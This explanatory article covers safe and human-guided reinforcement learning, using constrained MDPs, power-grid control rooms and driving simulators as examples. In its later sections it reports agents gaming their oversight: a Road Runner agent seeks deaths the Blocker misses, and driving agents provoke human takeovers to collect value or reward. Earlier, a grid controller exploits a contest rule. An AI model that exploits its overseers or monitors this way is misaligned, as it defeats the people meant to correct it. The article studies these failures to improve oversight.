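# Human-guided reinforcement learning under safety constraints, and how to check that the agent learned the intended strategy

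## Reinforcement learning, safety constraints and human guidance

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and learns to favour the actions that lead to higher total scores. Engineers apply the method to robots, vehicles, power grids and medical treatment planning, where some mistakes are too harmful to let the agent learn by making them. Safe reinforcement learning therefore limits harmful behaviour as well as scoring results. In human-guided, or human-in-the-loop, reinforcement learning, a person helps train the agent by demonstrating the task, correcting the agent or overruling it. Many projects combine the two approaches. The person usually has a strategy in mind as well as a result, but the agent's score and its number of safety violations may not show whether it has learned that strategy.

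A car learning to cross a town is an example of a reinforcement learning agent. At each moment the agent observes a state, made up of the car's speed, the distance to the next junction and the position of a cyclist ahead. It picks an action, such as braking, holding its speed or pulling out to pass. The state then changes, and the agent receives a reward, say 10 points for each block it covers. The agent chooses actions using a rule called the policy, which is usually a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a probability for each action. The return is the total reward over a trip, usually with a discount that shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, three blocks in a row are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 points. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return, which is the average return over all the trips the policy might produce. Such a problem is called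 a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reinforcement learning for tasks such as chess, where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not. Human-guided training fits this description less well, because the human also cares how the agent reaches the goal. Xiao, Wang and colleagues, in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, describe policies as the strategies that an agent develops. This common usage can hide the difference between what the agent learned and what the human wanted, so it helps to separate the terms. The policy is the rule the agent has learned, while the strategy is the rule, or order of priorities, that the human wants it to act on, including in situations nobody has shown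 it.

### A limit beside the reward

The reward so far does not discourage the car from squeezing past cyclists. The designers could subtract points for it, but they would have to guess the right number in advance. If the penalty is too small, the car squeezes past anyway, and if it is too large, the car hardly drives. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that a fixed penalty does not guarantee that the agent respects any particular limit.

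The standard remedy is to keep a second account. Besides the reward, each step produces a safety cost, a number that is never negative: here 1 if the car passes within a metre of a cyclist, and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process, a framework that the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in 1999, asks for the policy π that will

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the expected return, C(π) is the expected total safety cost of a trip, and d is a limit that the designers choose.

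Most learning algorithms cannot handle a limit directly, so the Lagrangian method turns it into an adjustable penalty. The agent maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with λ points off for each unit of safety cost. Kushwaha and colleagues call λ the "price" of a violation. After each round of training the algorithm updates it:

new λ = old λ + α(C(π) − d), but never below zero,

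where α is a step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

For example, suppose that every trip includes one cyclist on a narrow road. Squeezing past saves time worth 4 points and has a safety cost of 1. The limit is 0.25, or one close pass in four trips, and α is 2. λ starts at 0, so the agent squeezes past every time. This exceeds the limit by 0.75, so λ rises to 1.5. Squeezing past still gains 2.5 points, so the agent keeps doing it. λ then rises to 3, which reduces the gain to 1 point. When λ reaches 4.5, squeezing past loses half a point, and the agent stays behind the cyclist. The safety cost drops to zero, λ falls by 0.5 a round, and squeezing past soon gains points again.

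Real training runs can swing in the same way. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and adds a controller to damp the oscillation. The agent exceeds the limit on every upswing, so a policy that ends up within the limit may have broken it many times during training. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise criticize many algorithms for constrained problems for ensuring safety only once learning has converged.

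In the example, the policy that earns the most reward within the limit of 0.25 is random. The car squeezes past on a quarter of its trips, chosen by chance, and keeps back on the rest. This is a known feature of constrained problems, not a bug in the algorithm. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a random mixture of actions can exactly meet a limit that a fixed choice would break. But a driving instructor who had told the car to give cyclists room would probably not accept this policy as following that rule.

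### What an average conceals

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a numerical example. The limit on mean cost per episode is 25, where an episode is one complete attempt at the task. A policy runs for 100 episodes and incurs a cost of zero in 90 of them and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the limit, but one episode in ten incurs four times the limit. The Lagrangian penalty does not correct this because λ responds only to the mean, so two policies with the same mean cost get the same penalty, however differently their costs are spread over episodes.

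They also measured the effect on a simulated navigation task with hazards around the goal. They trained agents with five standard algorithms and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, again with a cost limit of 25. Four of the algorithms exceeded the limit even on average, with mean costs between 47 and 55. The fifth, Constrained Policy Optimization, had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also mostly failed at the task, with a return of 2.9, while three of the others reached about 25. Each figure comes from only three or four training runs, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap between 19 and 139. Penalising the worst episodes more heavily did not solve the problem on this task, because return collapsed before the bad episodes came within the limit. The same kind of tightening did work on two simulated running robots, for which episodes that were both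 safe and fast were common.

An average can also hide where violations occur. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy an average limit on violations by never breaking the rule in easy scenarios and breaking it often in a hard one. Under that study's limit of 5 per cent, a policy facing twenty equally common scenarios could break the rule every time in one of them, never in the others, and still comply. The study's remedy is a separate limit for each scenario. For the car, the hard scenario might be a cyclist at dusk on an unlit road, which may well be the case the instructor had most in mind.

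Designers can also set stricter limits. They can cap the cost of every step, as with the torque in a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once may ruin the hardware. They can cap the probability of a failure, or the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes. Some add a shield, which blocks actions that break a formal safety rule. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) sets the strictest limit of these by requiring the expected cost to stay at zero. Since costs are never negative, nothing can offset a violation in that average.

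Setting such a limit is easier than confirming that a policy meets it. Vignola and colleagues note that computing an exact expected cost would take infinitely many runs, so experimenters estimate it from a finite number. A policy that commits a violation in 3 per cent of its runs still has about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no violations in 100 independent runs.

### Forms of guidance

Guidance is any human signal that shapes what the agent learns. In a demonstration, the person drives the route and the agent learns from the recording. In an intervention, the person blocks or replaces the agent's action as it happens, for instance by taking the wheel. In evaluative feedback, the person scores what the agent has just done, often as +1 or −1. When giving advice, the person proposes an action for a particular situation, such as holding back behind a bicycle. A preference is a choice between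 two stretches of driving. A stated constraint is a rule the person expresses in words or symbols, such as a minimum passing distance.

*CueLearner* (2025) observes that demonstrations and advice require the trainer to supply good actions, whereas a plus or minus is easy to give but carries little information. It proposes an intermediate form, relative feedback, in which the trainer indicates how to change the action, for example "slower" or "further left". *OHP-RL* (2026), which uses human interventions to train robots that handle objects, acknowledges that people sometimes intervene badly.

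Most of these signals also leave out the human's reason for giving them. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates an intervention with a grid of squares, one of which is a goal worth +1 while others are lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into lava, the human blocks the move, leaves the agent where it was and sends it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent does not learn from this that a person intervened. It observes only that it tried to move, stayed in place and received a large negative reward, as it would if the grid itself worked that way. The human meant "keep out of lava", but the signal covers only one move from one square, so whether the agent learns to avoid lava elsewhere depends largely on how it generalises.

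### In training and in operation

"Human in the loop" has two meanings. Abel and colleagues use it for a person who takes part in the agent's learning process. Their example is a household robot whose engineers move it between simulation, practice rooms and real homes, and step in when it is about to break something or hurt someone. The term can also mean a person who supervises a finished system, such as the safety driver in a car that has stopped learning. From here on, it has the first meaning unless the word "operation" appears next to it.

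Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, place human involvement in four phases: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. Developers may repeat the phases several times, and some agents continue to learn after deployment. The phase still matters because a takeover during learning can change the policy, while a takeover during operation, once the policy is fixed, changes only what happens on that occasion. The car will make the same choice the next time it is in the same state.

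If a supervisor catches the car's errors, a low accident count reflects both the car and the supervisor, so it cannot show what the policy would do alone. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez consider a means of human intervention mandatory for any real-world system, but add that it does not make the agent safe by itself.

### Performance, verification and validation

Suppose that training is over and the human no longer guides the car. The easiest next step is to measure performance. On test trips, the car averages eleven minutes and 0.1 close passes per trip, against a limit of 0.25 close passes. These figures may be poor predictors of its performance on other streets, and they don't show why the car kept its distance when it did.

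Engineers also distinguish between verification and validation. NASA describes verification as checking whether the team built the product right, and validation as checking whether it built the right product. For verification, NASA expects proof by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that the system complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements document. Validation can use the same techniques, but it has to show that the product serves its purpose in its intended environment, to the satisfaction of the people who need it.

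A requirement for the car might be that it leaves at least 1.5 metres when it passes a cyclist. Verification checks whether it does, and validation includes asking whether 1.5 metres was the right requirement. That distance may be too small at high speed, or the instructor may have wanted the car to wait behind the bicycle until the other lane was empty and never thought to say so. NASA's handbook for software engineers covers this second possibility. Its validation tasks include confirming with stakeholders that the requirements are correct and complete, and it also lists implied requirements, such as that a system should do one thing before another. An order of priorities that a trainer conveys by grabbing the wheel is very often an implied requirement of this kind.

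A trained policy can therefore score highly but break a written rule, or follow every written rule but drive in a way its trainer would reject. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez treat the match between the agent's objective and the true objective as part of safety, and say that without this match, no algorithm, however good, will make the agent safe.

Human guidance should help an agent learn the intended strategy, because people can use it to convey wishes that nobody managed to write into the reward. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that research on human feedback has concentrated on how agents learn from people, and has paid less attention to how people can tell whether their feedback improved the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, raises a similar concern about agents that learn to manage communication networks from old operating records. Such an agent may learn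 a stable control rule, or it may exploit patterns left by the procedures in force at the time.

The car could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the instructor took the wheel whenever the car crowded a cyclist, and all the cyclists in training rode on streets with a painted cycle lane. By the end of training, the car hangs back on those streets and rarely needs correcting. It may be responding to the cyclists or to the paint, and its return and safety cost on the training streets would be the same either way. After guided training, what would show that the agent learned the strategy the human intended?

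## Why safety-constrained deployments want a human-guided strategy

That question matters only if a strategy has value beyond the results it produces. A passenger whose car never crowds a cyclist might not care whether the car is responding to cyclists or to paint. An organisation that deploys an agent has three reasons to want it to be safe in the experts' way, as well as to have few recorded violations. First, an agent that learns by trial and error must try a dangerous act, or one like it, before it can learn to avoid that act, so a person who knows the danger should steer the agent. Second, a written safety cost leaves out part of what experts mean by "safe". Third, people who supervise the agent, or take over from it, must be able to predict what it will do.

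The objections to each step are decisive in some settings and weak in others. Power grids make a good test because they have reliable simulators, strict limits and staff who usually keep the final decision. A transmission operator, the company that runs a high-voltage grid, must keep the current in every line below a limit. An overloaded line disconnects and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too and cause a blackout. Control room staff can relieve a congested line by redispatching, which means paying some power plants to produce more and others less. They can also change the grid's topology by switching lines or rearranging connections inside substations. Switching is cheap, but there are far too many combinations to check by hand.

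### Learning about danger without causing it

In Abel and colleagues' lava example, the human blocked the fatal step before the agent could take it. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) notes that on-the-spot guidance can reduce an agent's random or dangerous actions. *Humans as Safety Constraints* (2026), a survey of 100 studies, treats the human as one of the system's safety constraints, on the grounds that purely algorithmic approaches leave gaps.

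Human guidance seems unnecessary when an agent can train in a simulator, where it can repeatedly black out a power grid without hurting anyone. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learned to switch lines and substations in simulation. Combined with an optimiser for redispatching, it had a survival rate of 82 per cent on a simulated grid, against 75 per cent for redispatching alone. If the designers also need a safety limit, they can train the agent with a constrained algorithm in the simulator.

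Learning may even be unnecessary. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, built a controller for a contest in running a simulated power grid. The controller lists promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios, and the learned components the team had tried in earlier versions brought no detectable benefit.

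These results carry over to a real grid only as far as the simulator resembles it. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested this by planning switching actions for one forecast and then changing the wind. They raised or lowered all wind power by 10 per cent, or raised it by 25 per cent in one half of the grid and lowered it by as much in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still worked better than doing nothing. A small share did much worse, with overloads that the team called potentially disastrous.

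The 2026 controller depends on its simulator in a different way. The contest includes attacks that disconnect lines, but its rules cancel an attack on a region if one of the region's attackable lines is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each of three regions. Over 764 practice scenarios, it faced 62 attacks and completed 706 scenarios, compared with 2,378 attacks and 679 completed scenarios when the team turned this feature off. As Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge, a real attacker could choose another line and benefit from the spare capacity that the controller had given up. They designed the trick deliberately and describe it openly, but an agent learning by trial and error could find it by itself and score just as well.

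Simulation therefore works well where the physics is well understood and the forecasts are good, which covers much of grid control. It works less well where the agent deals with people, such as cyclists or patients, because the simulator's builders have to guess how those people will behave. Even a perfect simulator only makes trials harmless, so someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

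### What experts mean by safe

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) write in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that experienced grid operators rely on knowledge that is hard to express in mathematics. An experiment by Fuxjäger and colleagues shows how much a single safety measure can miss. They gave their agent a setting, α, that runs from 0 (redispatching only) to 1 (switching only), and tested the agent on 245 simulated days with congestion. In the table, congestion is a percentage of the congestion that remains if nobody acts. Switching is a percentage of the amount the switching-only agent used, and redispatching is a percentage of the amount the redispatching-only agent used.

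| α | Congestion left | Switching | Redispatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

Four of the five settings remove more than 99 per cent of the congestion, so a safety cost based on congestion would hardly distinguish them. But for control room staff, they are very different ways of running a grid. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect real operators to skip some of the less useful switching actions and redispatch instead, to limit the number of switching operations.

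The obvious response is to write such preferences down, as the Dutch transmission operator TenneT did for a planning tool that recommends topology changes for the next day. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, lists the objectives. Besides limiting the load on each line, they are to change the grid's layout as few times a day as possible, keep each layout simple, and keep the steps between layouts small. The developers worked these out in regular contact with operators. This is human guidance in the form of stated objectives, and no one has to correct an agent while it learns.

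Even so, the list of objectives did not determine every choice. The tool's optimiser selects 20 to 30 strategies with different trade-offs, and the operator chooses among them, sometimes using information that the computation lacked. The developers also plan additions, such as excluding switches that nobody can operate remotely. Written objectives can replace much of the guidance when experts can say what they care about and have time to correct the list. They work less well for priorities that experts notice only when something violates them.

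A more awkward objection is that the experts' strategy may be worse than what a machine would find alone. Viebahn and colleagues report that the tool's strategies were significantly better than those operators often consider. People are also inconsistent, especially under time pressure. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an account from the Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid, Steiner says staff often had no time to analyse all their data, so they could not guarantee the cheapest decision every time. An agent that closely copied operators would also learn their mistakes.

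The objection is convincing about individual moves but less so about priorities. An operator may overlook the best of several thousand switching plans and still be right that a simple layout is worth a slightly higher load. Marot and colleagues describe how an agent's discoveries can be combined with operators' judgment. The agent proposes an action that operators would not normally take, they approve it, and it becomes part of their practice. Letting the agent find its own strategy makes most sense where results arrive quickly and measure everything that matters. If the main concern is a rare disaster, a better average over a few months is poor evidence that the agent's priorities are better than the operators'.

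### When a guard is enough

If a shield blocks every unsafe action, the strategy underneath seems to matter only for performance. Shielding is a form of what aerospace engineers call run-time assurance, which has an impressive record. One example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and Li (2023) report in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that it had saved 13 pilots since the autumn of 2014. The controller it guards is the human pilot. The system uses no machine learning and does not need information about what the pilot was trying to do.

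The task suits a guard unusually well because it has one hazard, the ground, and one simple response, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. Hobbs and Li also list the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The designers built these priorities into the guard as an expert strategy, so it waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up.

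A guard's usefulness also depends on the policy it guards. A policy that kept flying close to the limit would trigger the guard constantly, and people tend to switch off systems that intervene too often. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot thought that pilots would probably turn the collision system off after a single mistake.

Grid operators must keep lines from overheating, voltages within a range, and the system stable after a disturbance. A benchmarking report from NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found no topology optimisation tool that handles all three automatically, accurately and at scale. A shield that checks only the load on each line would leave voltage and stability to the policy. Shields can provide most of the protection where hazards are few and easy to measure and a safe response is always available, but elsewhere the deployer still has reason to care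 about the agent's strategy.

### Predictability and attention

Supervisors need to know what an agent is likely to do next and when it is likely to fail. TenneT found that a new set of strategies every day could overload the operators, who have to understand a plan thoroughly before they use it. In its first deployment, the tool therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the developers planned to update about once a month after evaluating new strategies with the operators. This probably sacrifices some efficiency on any given day, but the operators know the options.

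People can also trust an agent that is hard to work with. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), participants gave their highest trust ratings to an agent that kept adjusting in real time, although it also caused the greatest workload. Failures and slow responses increased in some cases, which suggests that the adjustments made the agent less predictable.

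However, predictability helps little if nobody is paying attention. Marot and colleagues suggest that constant supervision may be physiologically impossible. They also describe the "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which people who watch a reliable system gradually disengage. When they suddenly have to intervene, they do not know what has gone wrong or where. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations. This objection is strongest where failures are rare and the time to react is short. One possible answer is to have the agent call for help, so that the human does not have to watch constantly.

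### A budget for alarms

Marot and colleagues tested that idea in the 2021 competition "Learning to run a power network with trust", which attracted 100 participants. Each agent had to run part of a simulated grid through 24 week-long scenarios, acting every five minutes. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The agent could raise an alarm when it had low confidence in its own actions, and each alarm had to specify which of three areas it expected trouble in.

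To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent a budget that represented the operator's attention. Each alarm used 1 unit. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day while the agent raised no alarms, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours for the next.

An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. A later alarm would leave an operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. An agent that got through a scenario without a blackout received the full 100 alarm points. If there was a blackout, the agent earned up to 100 points for a valid alarm, depending on its timing and whether it named the right area, and lost 200 points if it had raised no valid alarm. Alarms made up 30 per cent of the final score, and the cost of running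 the grid made up the other 70 per cent.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. Of the eight scenarios each one failed, the winner gave a valid alarm in five and the runner-up in four. In the winner's other three failures, the alarm came only ten minutes before the blackout, often when the blackout followed an attack too quickly for any useful warning. In one scenario the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, ran out of budget and then made a long series of changes. Marot and colleagues could see no plan in those changes. They also looked for signs that an agent had let the grid fail at a convenient moment to collect points for an earlier alarm, and found none. They concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

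A follow-up experiment suggests that good alarms are difficult because better control makes an agent's failures harder to predict from outside. The experiment used a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. With an agent that never acted, the rule gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios. With an expert agent that simulated its options, it succeeded in only 10. An improved rule raised these figures to 21 and 13. The expert agent could often rescue the grid from states that triggered the rule, so the rule wasted alarms. When the expert agent did fail, the reasons were less obvious.

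This competition represented the operator only as a number, so the results cannot show whether a real person would have understood an alarm or prevented the blackout. An alarm also warns the operator that the agent may fail, but doesn't indicate what the agent will do in the meantime.

### Grid control rooms in 2025 and 2026

TenneT has since tested its planning tool with all eight senior operators who use it in the control room (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*). On scales from 0 to 100, the operators averaged 90 for completing tasks and 69.2 for trust. Three of them also rated the tool's usability, at 91.7. The operators make every decision, but the tool never recommended a poor solution during the test, so the test did not show whether they would notice one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical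 Infrastructures* (2025) recommends introducing such tools gradually, so that operators can learn and build trust.

Reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage. AI4REALNET, a European research project, has released open-source agents that recommend switching and redispatching to operators. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists the software at the "sandbox" stage and presents it as a way to extend operators' judgment. According to its 2026 slides, AI4REALNET planned to integrate the components at the French transmission operator RTE in April 2026. One of the project's two grid applications resembles the 2021 alarms. It alerts the operator when limited data rule out full autonomy, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. A German project described in *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* also uses reinforcement learning to choose topologies and aims to build a recommender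 for control rooms.

American grid operators take a similar position. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, discusses machine learning as a source of recommendations for staff. The chief strategy officer of PJM, which coordinates a large grid in the eastern United States, rules out autonomous operation. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever".

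Swissgrid is the clearest counterexample. Its software buys control energy, the short-notice power that keeps production and consumption equal. The software began as an advisory tool, but sceptical staff hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. The company brought in interns to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned it into an autopilot that selects and activates the energy without waiting for approval. Operators oversee it and regularly check the results. Steiner gives no figures for savings or errors, so the company's account is weak evidence of how well this works, but it shows that leaving the final decision to a human can fail for lack of time.

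The difference between the two tasks helps explain why operators treat them differently. Balancing is routine and has a measurable cost, so the case for letting software find its own strategy is relatively strong. Congestion management involves rare failures, several kinds of limit and a list of preferences that operators are still extending. The argument for a strategy that experts recognise largely holds there, but experts don't necessarily have to teach it by correcting an agent during training. TenneT's operators convey their strategy through written objectives and by reviewing the shortlist. AI4REALNET is also exploring more direct methods. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, includes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their decisions.

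## How human guidance changes what the agent learns

TenneT's operators state their strategy in words, but a trainer who corrects an agent as it acts provides only examples. The training algorithm has to convert each example into numbers before a neural network can learn from it. Advice may become an extra term in the reward, called a shaped reward, while a takeover may become a penalty, a target or a comparison between two actions. Depending on the conversion, when a human grabs the steering wheel, the agent can learn to avoid what it just did, to copy how the human recovered, or to provoke another rescue.

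### Blocking dangerous actions

In the simplest scheme, a person vets every action before it takes effect. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this on three Atari games, which they slowed down so that a human could keep up. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward. After 4.5 hours, the researchers used the record of every decision to block or allow to train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict what the human would block. The Blocker then replaced the human, and the agent went on learning at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

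The researchers chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle out of a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it had to avoid losing a life on the first level. The agents had no catastrophes in the first two games and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one per 200 frames without oversight to one per 10,000 with it.

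Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could gain by dying. A death at the right moment makes the player repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waited for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. That position looks unlike the rest of the game, which presumably misled the Blocker, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 frames of training data. The retrained Blocker let through a twentieth as many deaths, which gave the final figure of 0.0001.

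The human's rule, "do not die on the first level", covers deaths in the top right-hand corner. The Blocker had learned only which images tended to precede a block. The agent had not learned the rule either, since it kept searching for deaths that the Blocker would miss.

The Blocker can also hide a bad policy, just as a human supervisor can. In Pong, the researchers attached the same Blocker to an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker still stopped every catastrophe.

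### Penalties that wear off

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties alone would teach the agent to avoid catastrophes. A human blocked catastrophes at first. Afterwards, nothing blocked them, but the agent received a large penalty for each one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. Catastrophes became much rarer, but they did not seem to be disappearing in any of the three games.

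To find out why, the researchers counted how often a Pong agent tried to enter the zone while the Blocker was on. During normal training, it tried about once in 80 episodes. The policy normally picks actions at random according to their probabilities. To test whether this caused the attempts, the researchers made the agent always take its most probable action, but it tried more often, about once in 13 episodes. Switching off learning alone reduced the rate to 3 in 1,000 episodes, and combining the two changes reduced it to zero. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

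This strongly suggests catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for everything it learns. Once the agent avoids the zone, it stops receiving examples of the penalty, and further training on ordinary play gradually overwrites what it had learned. Eventually it enters the zone again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it.

An agent that is still learning can follow a human's rule one hour and break it the next, even if nobody has changed the reward. Freezing the policy stops this drift but keeps whatever the network had learned by then. A test of one saved version is weak evidence of how the agent will behave after another day of training.

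### The price of watching

The human needed only 4.5 hours in these games because the agents were so bad at first. Saunders and colleagues estimate the oversight time, C, as

C = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the human spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes to learn from. Training the Blocker therefore took 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds of human time, or about 4.4 hours.

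After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the researchers had started with an agent that good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of nonstop watching, to teach one very simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimate at least a year.

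The formula is discouraging for the deployments that most need guidance, because their worst hazards are rare and their agents usually have some prior training. Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the human labor required. An agent could seek out catastrophes early (preferably in a simulator), or the system could call the human only when the agent enters an unfamiliar situation. People could also explain what made an action catastrophic, so that the classifier needs fewer examples.

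### Learning from takeovers

A driver who takes the wheel gives the agent more information than a block does, because the recording contains both the action the human rejected and a series of better ones. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) used such recordings to train a simulated car without any reward from the simulator. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect after taking it. The paper's method, HACO, instead learns a "proxy" value from the human, by raising the value of the human's actions and lowering the value of those the human overrode.

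HACO also penalizes the agent for each takeover, but only at the first step of the takeover. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the human's, where each action is a vector of steering and acceleration. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

Without this penalty, the car drove straight for the edge of the road and completed none of its test trips. During training, heading for the edge had forced the human to take over. The steps that followed had high proxy values because the human was driving, so the agent learned to trigger takeovers.

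A cruder penalty, a flat 1 per takeover, failed in a different way, with the car staying at its starting point throughout the tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to human reaction time. By the time a person takes over, the agent may already be steering away from danger, and a flat penalty punishes that correct action. The cosine penalty is smaller in such cases because the agent's action is similar to the person's.

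With the full method, the car completed 83 per cent of test trips after about 50 minutes of training, during which the human drove a little over a quarter of the time. Each failed variant ran only once, but failures this complete are unlikely to be due to chance. When people took over less often and drove for longer each time, the success rate fell to 40 per cent, although this too was a single run.

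Even the successful agents learned a habit that nobody had meant to teach. They drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions, because the human trainers usually braked to get the car out of trouble and the agents learned this recovery technique as a general way of driving. Similarly, if an instructor brakes whenever the car gets too close to a cyclist, the car might learn to brake often without learning to leave more room.

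### Proxy Value Propagation

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe a successor to HACO, first presented in 2023, that needs no separate charge for takeovers. Whenever the human is driving, the system records the human's action, a_h, and the action the agent would have taken, a_n. It then trains the value network Q to reduce the loss

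(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

The loss is zero when the network assigns a value of +1 to the human's action in state s and −1 to the overridden action. If both values are 0.2, the loss is 0.64 + 1.44 = 2.08, and training raises the value of the human's action and lowers that of the overridden action.

These targets exist only for moments when the human was driving. A second loss spreads the values to all other recorded steps:

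(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²,

where s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor of 0.99. An action that leads to a state whose best action is worth 1 therefore gets a value of 0.99, and an action ten steps earlier gets about 0.90. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest value. In a single run without this second loss, success on test trips was only 22 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the full method.

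A seemingly simpler method gives the agent +1 for each step the human drives and −1 for each action the human rejects. The agent can't learn from the −1, because learning from a reward requires knowing which state followed the action, and the human prevented the rejected action. The remaining +1 rewards the agent for losing control. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent learned nothing useful, however much the human helped. It could collect the most reward by always misbehaving, so that the human always drove.

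The agent still learns little from the two losses about how the car got into trouble. The second loss uses the best action available in the next state, so a drift towards a cyclist can receive the high value of the swerve that corrects it. A trainer who wants the car never to come that close has to intervene before the drift begins.

### Fewer crashes in training, more in testing

Peng and colleagues tested the method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, separate training and test roads, and a safety cost of 1 for each crash. The table compares it with TD3, the standard algorithm it builds on, and with SAC-Lagrangian, which handles the safety constraint with an adjustable penalty. The human row comes from recorded demonstrations, and the other rows show how the agents drove on the test roads without human help.

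| Driver | Training steps | Training crashes | Crashes per 1,000 training steps | Trips completed | Crashes per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | – | 97% | 0.39 |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% | 0.47 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% | 0.72 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% | 0.90 |

The guided agent crashed about 77 times in training, compared with 1,740 times for TD3, and it completed more test trips. For a team training a real vehicle, that difference in crashes could decide whether the project is possible. The crash rate per step was about the same for both agents, so guidance reduced crashes mainly by making training 25 times shorter.

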